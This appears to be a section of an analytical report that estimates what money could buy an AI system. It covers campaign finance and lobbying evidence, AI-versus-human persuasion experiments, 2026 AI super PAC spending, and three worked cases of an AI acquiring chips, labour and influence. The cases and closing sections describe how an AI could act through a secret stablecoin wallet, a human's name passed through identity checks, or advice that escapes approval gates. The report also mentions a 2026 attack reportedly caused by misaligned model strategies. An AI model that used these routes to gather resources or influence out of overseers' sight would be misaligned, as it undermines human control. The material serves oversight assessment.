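In *Why Is There So Little Money in Politics?*, Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003) concluded that campaign contributions mostly don't buy policy. In 2000, candidates, parties and other groups spent about $3 billion on US national elections, while the federal government spent nearly $2 trillion. If contributions could buy policy, companies should have been willing to pay far more. Only one in four earlier studies had found that money buys legislators' votes, and the link nearly disappeared once the three researchers allowed for differences between legislators and between the people they represent. For example, a legislator from an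 oil state would probably favour oil companies even without their money.

Ansolabehere and colleagues also found that most of the money came from individuals, who gave more as their incomes rose. They see giving more as a way of taking part in politics than as an investment. An AI would presumably give only to get results, so it would have less reason to give than these donors. But the paper predates super PACs, and a donor who can spend $50 million may get more attention than one limited to a few thousand dollars.

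Spending on contacting voters may do little to change whom they choose in a general election. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own. Campaigns in these experiments contacted some voters and not others, mostly on the doorstep, by phone or by post. On average, contact had no effect on which candidate people chose. Contact months before the vote sometimes changed people's choices at first, but the effect wore off by election day.

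Some campaigns do better than this average. Working America, a group linked to trade unions, ran early experiments to learn which voters it could persuade. In one state, according to Kalla and Broockman, using those results to choose whom to visit gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing by polls and intuition. They also found larger effects in primaries and in votes on ballot measures, where people can't simply follow their party. An AI could be good at such testing, though it would need people to knock on the doors. There is less evidence on television advertising, but a 2020 study of 59 online experiments by Alexander Coppock and colleagues found that political ads moved people's voting intentions by less than one percentage point on average.

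### Lobbyists and quiet issues

Anyone, including a foreign company, may pay a lobbyist. Lobbying firms must register within 45 days and name the client, the lobbyists and the issues, then report their income from the client every quarter. They must also name any other organisation that pays a substantial part of the bill and helps direct the work. Small contracts are exempt, and people who work for foreign governments generally have to disclose more under a separate law. Clients reported spending about $4.4 billion on federal lobbying in 2024.

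Money seems to help people get meetings. In an experiment that Kalla and Broockman published in 2016, a political group asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members. It told some offices that the members were donors and told the others only that they were local constituents. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when their offices were told the members were donors. Richard Hall and Frank Wayman found in 1990 that contributions were linked to how hard members of Congress worked on a bill in committee, which studies of final votes alone would have missed.

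The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argues that business does best on issues the public ignores, such as the rules for company takeovers. On these issues, legislators rely on the people who understand them, many of whom work for the companies concerned. One study of a 2004 tax break on foreign profits estimated that companies gained $220 for every dollar they spent lobbying for it. But companies with large foreign profits had the most reason to lobby, and they would have gained from the tax break whether or not they lobbied. Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 policy issues and found little relation between a side's resources and whether it won. The policy usually stayed the same, which suits a client who wants to stop a law.

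An AI with a moderate budget could probably get more by hiring a lobbyist than by spending on an election, if it wanted something obscure. It could research and draft detailed proposals itself, but it would need a lobbyist for the contacts, which can disappear. Jordi Blanes i Vidal and colleagues found that lobbyists who had once worked for a senator lost about a quarter of their income when that senator left office.

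### AI companies in the 2026 elections

Two rival networks of committees led the AI industry's election spending in 2026. Leading the Future, whose backers include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants light federal regulation. Public First, whose donors include Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, wants stricter rules. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and that Public First, by its own figures, spent more than $63 million.

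Other totals differ. *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) reports that crypto and AI super PACs together spent $250 million on federal races, $170.5 million of it from crypto, which leaves about $80 million for AI. Public First's own figure may include spending that White doesn't count. Transfers between committees also make double counting easy. By mid-October, Leading the Future's main committee had paid out $52 million, of which $47 million went to other committees (Libnanews, *Democratic primacy of 2028*, 2026).

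Donations were larger than the spending. *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and groups that hide their donors. Its publisher, Campaign Legal Center, campaigns for tighter rules on political money. Anthropic's share includes $40 million for a non-profit linked to Public First, and the company has barred the non-profit from spending that money on elections.

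The results in the table come mainly from NDTV Profit and from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

| Race | Money from AI groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York House seat, Democratic primary | $15 million for Alex Bores, $8 million against | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.1 million or more for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| Florida, governor | Over $2 million for Byron Donalds | Donalds won |
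| North Carolina House seat, Democratic primary | Over $1.6 million for Valerie Foushee | Foushee won narrowly |
| Colorado House seat | About $1.6 million for Manny Rutinel or against his opponent | Rutinel won |
| Michigan, Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers | Rogers lost |
| Maine, Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins | Collins lost |

Bores, who wrote New York's AI regulation law, was the networks' most expensive target. Public First spent nearly twice as much supporting him as Leading the Future spent opposing him, but he lost. The race also cost Leading the Future money. NDTV Profit reports that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after protests from OpenAI's staff. Both networks then largely avoided close general elections. Shortly before the vote, Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending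 had gone to contested general-election races.

Leading the Future backed 48 candidates, of whom 41 had won at the time of the count, with two races still undecided. Many of these candidates were in safe seats. If each had an 85 per cent chance of winning without the group's money, about 41 would be expected to win anyway. Public First backed 17 candidates, and 10 won.

White looked separately at the 12 competitive races called by the morning after the election. Crypto and AI groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. But most of the money on the losing side went to one Senate race in Ohio, where the crypto industry spent more than $64 million. White's figures for AI groups alone add up to about $7 million on losers and $2 million on winners, excluding a race where they backed both sides.

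Elon Musk spent more than both AI networks combined. Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk gave super PACs $486 million to back Republican candidates* (2026) reports that only two of the 40 candidates he backed with at least $100,000 won. He spent at least $215 million backing Ken Paxton, who received just under 43 per cent of the vote in the Texas Senate race. Paxton's opponent used Musk's spending against Paxton. Musk has since said that, in hindsight, he would probably have spent less.

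Donors often give the most to candidates who are in trouble, so these results don't prove that the money had no effect. Paxton might have done worse without Musk. The economist Steven Levitt dealt with this problem in 1994 by comparing House races in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once. An extra $100,000, in 1990 dollars, gained a candidate at most about a third of a percentage point.

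A winning candidate may also ignore the donor's wishes. Donalds came out in favour of state AI regulation that Leading the Future's funders oppose. But donors who want to block a law need fewer allies than those who want to pass one, since most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. The AI companies had also stopped benefiting from public inattention to AI. By election day, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good, according to an NBC exit poll that NDTV Profit cites.

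### If the AI is the better persuader

This evidence may not apply to AI, mainly because it comes from human campaigners and ordinary advertisements. An AI might be far more persuasive than either, in which case it would need money only to reach more people.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing how well AI models and people persuade others, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged typed messages with a person or an AI model for about 14 minutes, without being told which, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

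AI models raised agreement by about 13 points compared with the control group.

| Human persuaders | Rise in agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. None of the 275 people tested individually in the first two experiments was clearly better than the AI.

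The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

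In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and canvassers from a fundraising company raised it by less than 7 pence.

Most of the effect did not last. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after four and a half months.

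The study paid its participants, which is hard to do on a large scale. At £12 an hour, 14 minutes of a participant's time costs £2.80. The AI's side of the conversation is about 2,500 tokens, which costs roughly a cent at $5 per million tokens, or a few cents if rereading the conversation before each reply is also billed. A million such conversations would cost about £2.8 million in participant payments but less than $100,000 in computing. Outside a study, an AI would have to find people willing to talk to it for 14 minutes, probably more than once if it wanted the effect to last. Websites might also block its accounts.

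The experiments didn't test speech, face-to-face meetings or votes for candidates. In a 2025 study in *Nature*, Hause Lin and colleagues had an AI make the case for Kamala Harris to people likely to vote for Donald Trump. It moved them about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, so opinions of well-known candidates may be harder to change than opinions on policy. Nobody has shown what happens when both sides use equally persuasive AI systems, or when voters hear from these systems every day.

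### Advertising and the press

Advertising reaches people who would never agree to a long conversation. In the United States, anyone may pay for ads on public issues, but the ban on foreign money covers ads that support or oppose candidates. Television stations must identify the sponsor and keep public files on political ads. Google and Meta verify political advertisers' identities and publish their ads. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) used these published ads to study more than 300 online video campaigns. One ad praised a Democrat in Utah for fighting "against MAGA", Trump's political movement, and another called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior". An ordinary ad for a product or a company's reputation need not reveal who ultimately paid for it.

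Owning a news organisation may have more effect than buying space in one. Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan compared towns where cable companies had added Fox News by 2000 with towns where they hadn't, and estimated that the channel raised the Republican vote share by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. But building Fox News took years and hundreds of millions of dollars, and viewers had to choose to watch it.

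### Shares that carry votes

Americans and most foreigners may buy shares in listed American companies. Anyone who gains the power to vote or sell more than 5 per cent of a company's voting shares must disclose it publicly, normally within five business days. On the full form, the holder must give their identity, the source of the money and any plans for the company. Investors who don't seek control can file a shorter form. Fund managers with more than $100 million of listed shares must also report their holdings every quarter.

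Disclosing a large shareholding can raise the price of buying more shares. When Elon Musk revealed in April 2022 that he owned about 9 per cent of Twitter, its shares rose 27 per cent in a day. The Securities and Exchange Commission later sued him for disclosing the stake 11 days late, and alleged that the delay had saved him at least $150 million.

A small stake can be enough to change a company if other shareholders agree with its owner. In 2021 Engine No. 1, a new investment fund, won three seats on ExxonMobil's board with about 0.02 per cent of the shares, because several of the largest fund managers voted for its candidates. A study of American hedge funds that pressed companies for changes between 2001 and 2006 found that the funds achieved at least part of their aims in about two-thirds of cases, a better record than that of political donors. But some companies can't be influenced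 this way. Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60 per cent of the votes at Meta through special shares, so even someone who bought every share he doesn't own couldn't outvote him.

### What each purchase reveals

| Purchase | What the public learns | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gift to a candidate or super PAC | Donor's name, amount and date, sometimes only after the election | Who advised the donor |
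| Gift to a political non-profit | Usually only how the non-profit spends money on elections | The donor |
| Lobbying | Client, lobbyists, issues and quarterly cost | What the lobbyist said in meetings |
| Political advertising | The sponsor, and often the ad and its rough cost | People who fund the sponsor |
| Ordinary advertising | The ad itself | Who ultimately paid |
| More than 5 per cent of a company's votes | Holder, size of the stake and, on the full form, source of funds and plans | Smaller stakes, unless a large fund manager holds them |

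Super PACs can also obscure how they spend their money. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites Sledge's finding that Leading the Future had sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

None of these filings requires the filer to state whether a person or a program made the decision. The shareholding form comes closest, because it covers anyone with the power to vote the shares, even under an informal arrangement. An owner who let an AI vote a 6 per cent stake would still have to file in their own name and would be responsible for any false statement on the form.

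## Three worked estimates of what a sum would buy

The bookkeeping formula, N = S × c × (1 − l) / p(N) with N no larger than R, can give rough estimates for three buyers. In Case A, an AI system has $1 million in a stablecoin wallet, and nobody knows an AI controls it. In Case B, an AI openly manages a company with $100 million, and the company's human owner passes every identity check. In Case C, the staff of a large company follow an AI's advice on how to spend a purchasing budget of $10 billion.

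### The assumptions

The table gives the inputs to the estimate for renting Nvidia H100 chips for a year. Each entry is a central guess, with a plausible range in brackets.

| | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum (S) | $1 million | $100 million | $10 billion |
| Share the AI can direct (c) | 1, or 0 if sellers insist on a name | 0.8 (0.5–0.95) | 0.7 (0.3–0.9) |
| Losses (l) | 15% (5–40%) | 15% (5–40%) | 10% (5–20%) |
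| Hourly price of an H100 (p) | $3.53 ($2.74–4.50) | $2.95 ($2.35–4.50) | $3.69 ($2.59–6.75) |
| Most H100s it could get (R) | 32 (8–64) | 4,000 (1,000–6,000) | 100,000 (50,000–200,000) |

The prices are this year's rents. Case C's price also includes the 25 per cent rise (range 10 to 50) that such a large order would cause. The values of R are the least certain. Case A's is based on the assumption that a provider that doesn't know its customer's name would rent out one to eight servers. Case C's is based on the assumption of one to four of the 100-megawatt deals that AI developers sign, at about 50,000 chips per deal.

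Losses include money the AI spends badly. Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026), in *Agent Money Benchmark*, gave 12 AI models small budgets to buy data, in 80 tasks with simulated sellers and 76 research questions with live data. They estimated that the models wasted between $21.0 and $70.8 of every $100, counting the cost of running them. Nearly all of the best model's $21 loss came from research answers that missed points, and none came from payment errors. Three models passed 79 of the 80 payment tasks without a payment or budget error. But when a seller asked for a second payment for data already bought, models paid again in 52 of 108 cases. The sums were tiny, and the researchers' company runs the service that supplied the models, so the 5 to 40 per cent range is a judgement rather than a measurement.

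In Case A, the AI directs all of the $1 million and loses 15 per cent, which leaves $850,000. Renting one H100 for a year costs $3.53 an hour × 8,760 hours, or about $30,900, so the AI can rent 27 for the year. The tables that follow use the same method, and each row assumes the AI spends the whole sum on that row's item.

### Case A: a secret million

| | In a month | In a year |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 32 H100s (8–64) | 27 H100s (8–40) |
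| Labour | 150 errands (50–500) | 1,800 errands (600–6,000) |
| Equipment | 5 laptops or similar goods (0–10) | 50 (0–100) |
| Influence | Its own posts | Its own posts |

$850,000 would rent 330 H100s for a month, but the AI would probably not find a provider willing to rent that many to an anonymous customer. If it got 32, it would spend only about $82,000 of the money that month. The full sum would also pay for 34,000 errands at $25 each, but all of RentAHuman's customers together filled only 295 places in the site's first three weeks. The AI could publish as much as it liked, but lobbyists and political advertising generally require a named client.

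The most likely failure is that sellers of anything lasting refuse to deal with a buyer they can't identify. Losing the wallet to a freeze is less likely but would be worse. The Paypers reports that by 31 October 2026 Tether had helped three American agencies freeze more than 3,590 wallets holding about $1.6 billion. That is an average of roughly $446,000 each, so a wallet holding $1 million is large enough to attract a freeze, though a few very large wallets probably raise the average. If the chance of a freeze is 2 per cent a month (1 to 5), it is 22 per cent over a year (11 to 46). An AI that spread its spending evenly over the year would lose about a tenth of the money on average, but a freeze would take everything it had left.

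The payments would be public without revealing the payer's name. If somebody traced the wallet to an AI, investigators would look for the person or company legally responsible for the AI.

### Case B: an open company with $100 million

| | In a month | In a year |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 300 H100s (100–1,000) | 2,600 H100s (760–4,400) |
| Labour | 8 engineers hired (2–15) | 96 engineers hired (24–180) |
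| Equipment | Nothing large delivered | 20 electron microscopes (5–50) |
| Influence | A lobbying firm and some advertising | $68 million of campaigning ($30–90 million) |

After the owner's limits and the losses, the AI has $68 million to spend. That would employ 340 engineers for a year, but the company would have to recruit them, and the estimate assumes it can hire about eight a month. The money could instead cover more than 100 microscopes at about $600,000 each for the first year, but the company would have to wait for delivery and find suitable rooms for them.

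The money would be easier to spend on politics. The AI could spend more than Leading the Future did on the 2026 elections, but the spending might achieve little.

The most likely failure is that a person or a bank cuts the AI off. Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *AI Agents Are Acting on Their Own* reports that Morgan Stanley has begun blocking outside agents and that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi are restricting them. According to The Blaze's *Banks warn customers* (2026), Wells Fargo and Citi have told customers that if they let an agent handle their money, they are responsible for its mistakes.

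Other companies welcome agents. The Paypers' *Stripe launches Treasury for AI agents* (2026) describes a service that lets an agent pay invoices and move funds, while the business decides which payments need a human's approval. One founder plans to have his agent pay contractors but will still approve every payment himself. If the owner of a $100 million company did the same, the AI could spend only as fast as the owner could read its requests.

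Bad management could also ruin the company. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* describes a visit to the San Francisco shop managed by Luna, an AI. Luna was offline, and the employee could not take payment without authorisation. The customers then spent about two weeks exchanging emails with Luna, and their mugs arrived broken. A company whose 96 engineers all needed an AI's permission could lose far more in an afternoon.

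Very little in Case B would stay hidden. Suppliers would know the owner's name and that an AI was in charge, and the public could read the company's job advertisements and lobbying reports.

### Case C: advice on $10 billion

| | In a month | In a year |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 2,000 H100s (500–10,000) | 100,000 H100s (41,000–200,000) |
| Labour | 200 contractors (50–500) | 2,400 contractors (600–6,000) |
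| Equipment | No new server racks running | 240 racks (0–650) |
| Influence | Attention from suppliers | More attention from suppliers |

The staff follow enough of the AI's advice that $6.3 billion of the spending is useful to it. This would rent 195,000 H100s for a year, but the company can reserve only 100,000, for about $3.2 billion.

It could instead spend the money on its own data centre. Epoch AI estimates a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, $30 billion of it for computing hardware. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) gives estimates of $35 billion from the brokers Bernstein and $50–60 billion from Nvidia. At Epoch AI's figure, $6.3 billion would build about 143 megawatts.

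The chairman of the manufacturer Foxconn expects a gigawatt of Nvidia's newest systems to cost up to $47 billion, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. That pays for up to 3,557 racks of servers at about $9.1 million each, or $13.2 million each including a share of the building and all other costs. The AI's $6.3 billion would buy about 480 racks at the higher figure, and the table assumes that half would be running within a year. That may be optimistic for a company without a site. Quartz (2026) reports that xAI was aiming to bring Colossus 2, the fastest of this year's five gigawatt-scale projects, to a gigawatt in 12 months.

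$6.3 billion is more than all clients together reported spending on federal lobbying in 2024. But a purchasing department pays suppliers, and other people in the company decide on political spending, so c is close to zero for lobbying.

Here too, the plan would most likely fail because somebody refused, and many more people could refuse. Chip makers, power companies, landlords and the company's own directors would all have to agree to a purchase on this scale. Quartz (2026) describes a $16 billion financing for a data centre in Michigan that took months of stop-and-start negotiations with investors. A company with cash can skip the lenders, but not the other approvals. For controls inside the company, Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues, in *Does Your AI Need a Boss?*, recommend treating an agent somewhat like an employee, in that having access to a system does not authorise the agent to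 use it. They also recommend approval gates and regular tests of whether the agent defers to human decisions. An AI that only gives advice might escape such controls, because a human places every order.

Outsiders would soon notice the purchases. Epoch AI uses building, water and air-quality permits to work out how fast data centres are being built. But the permits name the company, and only its staff and internal records could show that an AI had chosen the site. The public would therefore see more of the spending in Case C than in the other cases, but would learn the least about the AI's part in it.

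### Which assumption matters most

Secrecy might limit a small buyer, while price, queues and human consent might limit a large one. We can test this roughly by changing one assumption at a time and keeping the others at their central values. The figures show how many H100s each buyer could get for a year.

| What changes | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing (central estimate) | 27 | 2,600 | 100,000 |
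| Share the AI can direct | 0–27 | 1,600–3,100 | 84,000–100,000 |
| Losses | 19–31 | 1,900–2,900 | 100,000 |
| Price | 22–32 | 1,700–3,300 | 100,000 |
| Most it could get | 8–27 | 1,000–2,600 | 50,000–195,000 |
| Twice the money | 32 | 4,000 | 100,000 |

If one provider will sell to it, the AI in Case A can buy 27 chips with or without a named owner, because its money runs out first. Secrecy therefore limits its computing less than expected, but it does rule out some other purchases. With a person willing to sign, the AI could spend $850,000 on four engineers for a year, or on a microscope with a room and an operator.

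The expectation about the large buyer is partly right. Queues and consent limit Case C, but price doesn't affect how many chips the company rents, because it still has money left after reserving all it can. Price does matter if the company builds its own data centers, since the same $6.3 billion would pay for 180 megawatts at Bernstein's estimate and 105 at the top of Nvidia's range.

Case B gains the most from more money, and no single assumption dominates it. These results depend on the guesses for R, so an assessor who wants a better estimate of Case C should start by asking suppliers what they could deliver.

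### Common mistakes

Counting paper wealth as cash is the easiest way to get such an estimate badly wrong. Suppose Case B's $100 million were 100 million of the company's own tokens, priced at $1 in a constant-product pool that holds 10 million tokens and $10 million. Selling them all there would raise about $9.1 million, and the yearly estimate would fall from 2,600 chips to about 240.

A second mistake is to treat frictions as independent, as the formula does when it multiplies them. The Binance theft in October caused several at once. *Hackers steal $6.3bn from Binance in record heist blamed on North Korea* (2026) reports that the exchange halted withdrawals and expected to resume them within 45 hours. Ether fell by nearly 6 per cent at one point and reached a two-month low, according to Geo News' *Crypto platform Binance confirms major hack, more than $2.5bn frozen* (2026). A customer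 who had planned to pay a supplier with ether from a Binance account would have been unable to send it while its value fell. Stablecoin issuers were also closely checking unusual transfers that day. Multiplying separate estimates of the chance of a price fall, a delay and a freeze would make that combination look far rarer than it is.

Rules and prices can also change during the year the estimate covers. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* reports that one index put the rent of a B300 at $7.19 an hour in late November, down from $7.72 at the end of October but up from $4.55 a year earlier. The latest fall came as new American export rules left Asian data centres with spare capacity, which they offered to American buyers, though prices had already been falling in October. Freedom Bunker reports that an unusual number of used B300 systems came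 up for sale after the November rule. A rule aimed at China may therefore have made Case B slightly cheaper.

Congress could instead lower c by giving owners more reason to approve every step themselves. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes a bill announced on 1 October, the AI Agent Accountability Act, under which companies that build or run agents could face civil and criminal liability if the agents hack something.

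Finally, assessors may forget that a willing human can remove several obstacles at once. A bank, a cloud company, a landlord, an equipment maker and an engineer might each hesitate to accept an AI with nobody behind it, and the AI would rarely persuade all five. But if one person's name would satisfy them all, the AI only has to find that person. The Paypers' *Bank of Bots rolls out financial infrastructure for AI agents* reports a start-up's claim to have made the first loan to an AI agent. According to the lender, a human passed the one identity check, and the agent then applied for the loan, signed the agreement and received the stablecoins in its own wallet.

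### If the buyer is cleverer than the assessor

All these numbers rest on a list of what an AI might buy and from whom. A far more capable AI would probably find sellers, substitutes and arrangements that aren't on the list, and nobody can estimate a range for options they haven't thought of. Two attacks in 2026 give this objection some support, because neither would appear in an estimate of what money can buy. OpenAI blamed the attack on Hugging Face on "models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks", according to Dickinson Wright. Independent researchers have also tied OpenAI's agents to a May attack on RubyGems, a registry of software packages, which OpenAI says it is investigating.

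An AI cannot get licences, factories or other people's consent by planning alone. However good the plan, a new factory takes time to build and equip. If the AI directed every dollar and wasted nothing (c = 1, l = 0), it would get 32 chips instead of 27 in Case A and 3,900 instead of 2,600 in Case B, but still 100,000 in Case C. To do better, it would have to raise R. Some of the richest companies in the world have been trying to do that all year, and they paid far more for memory chips than a year earlier but got only slightly more of them.

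This reply is strongest over a month or a year, and for goods that one particular supplier or regulator controls. It is weaker when thousands of people could provide what the AI needs, because a persuasive AI has to convince only one of them to let it use their name or rent it a server. The reply also applies only to how many chips the AI has, not to how well it uses them. If better software let each chip do ten times as much work, the 27 chips in Case A would do the work of 270, without a new purchase that anyone could refuse or notice.
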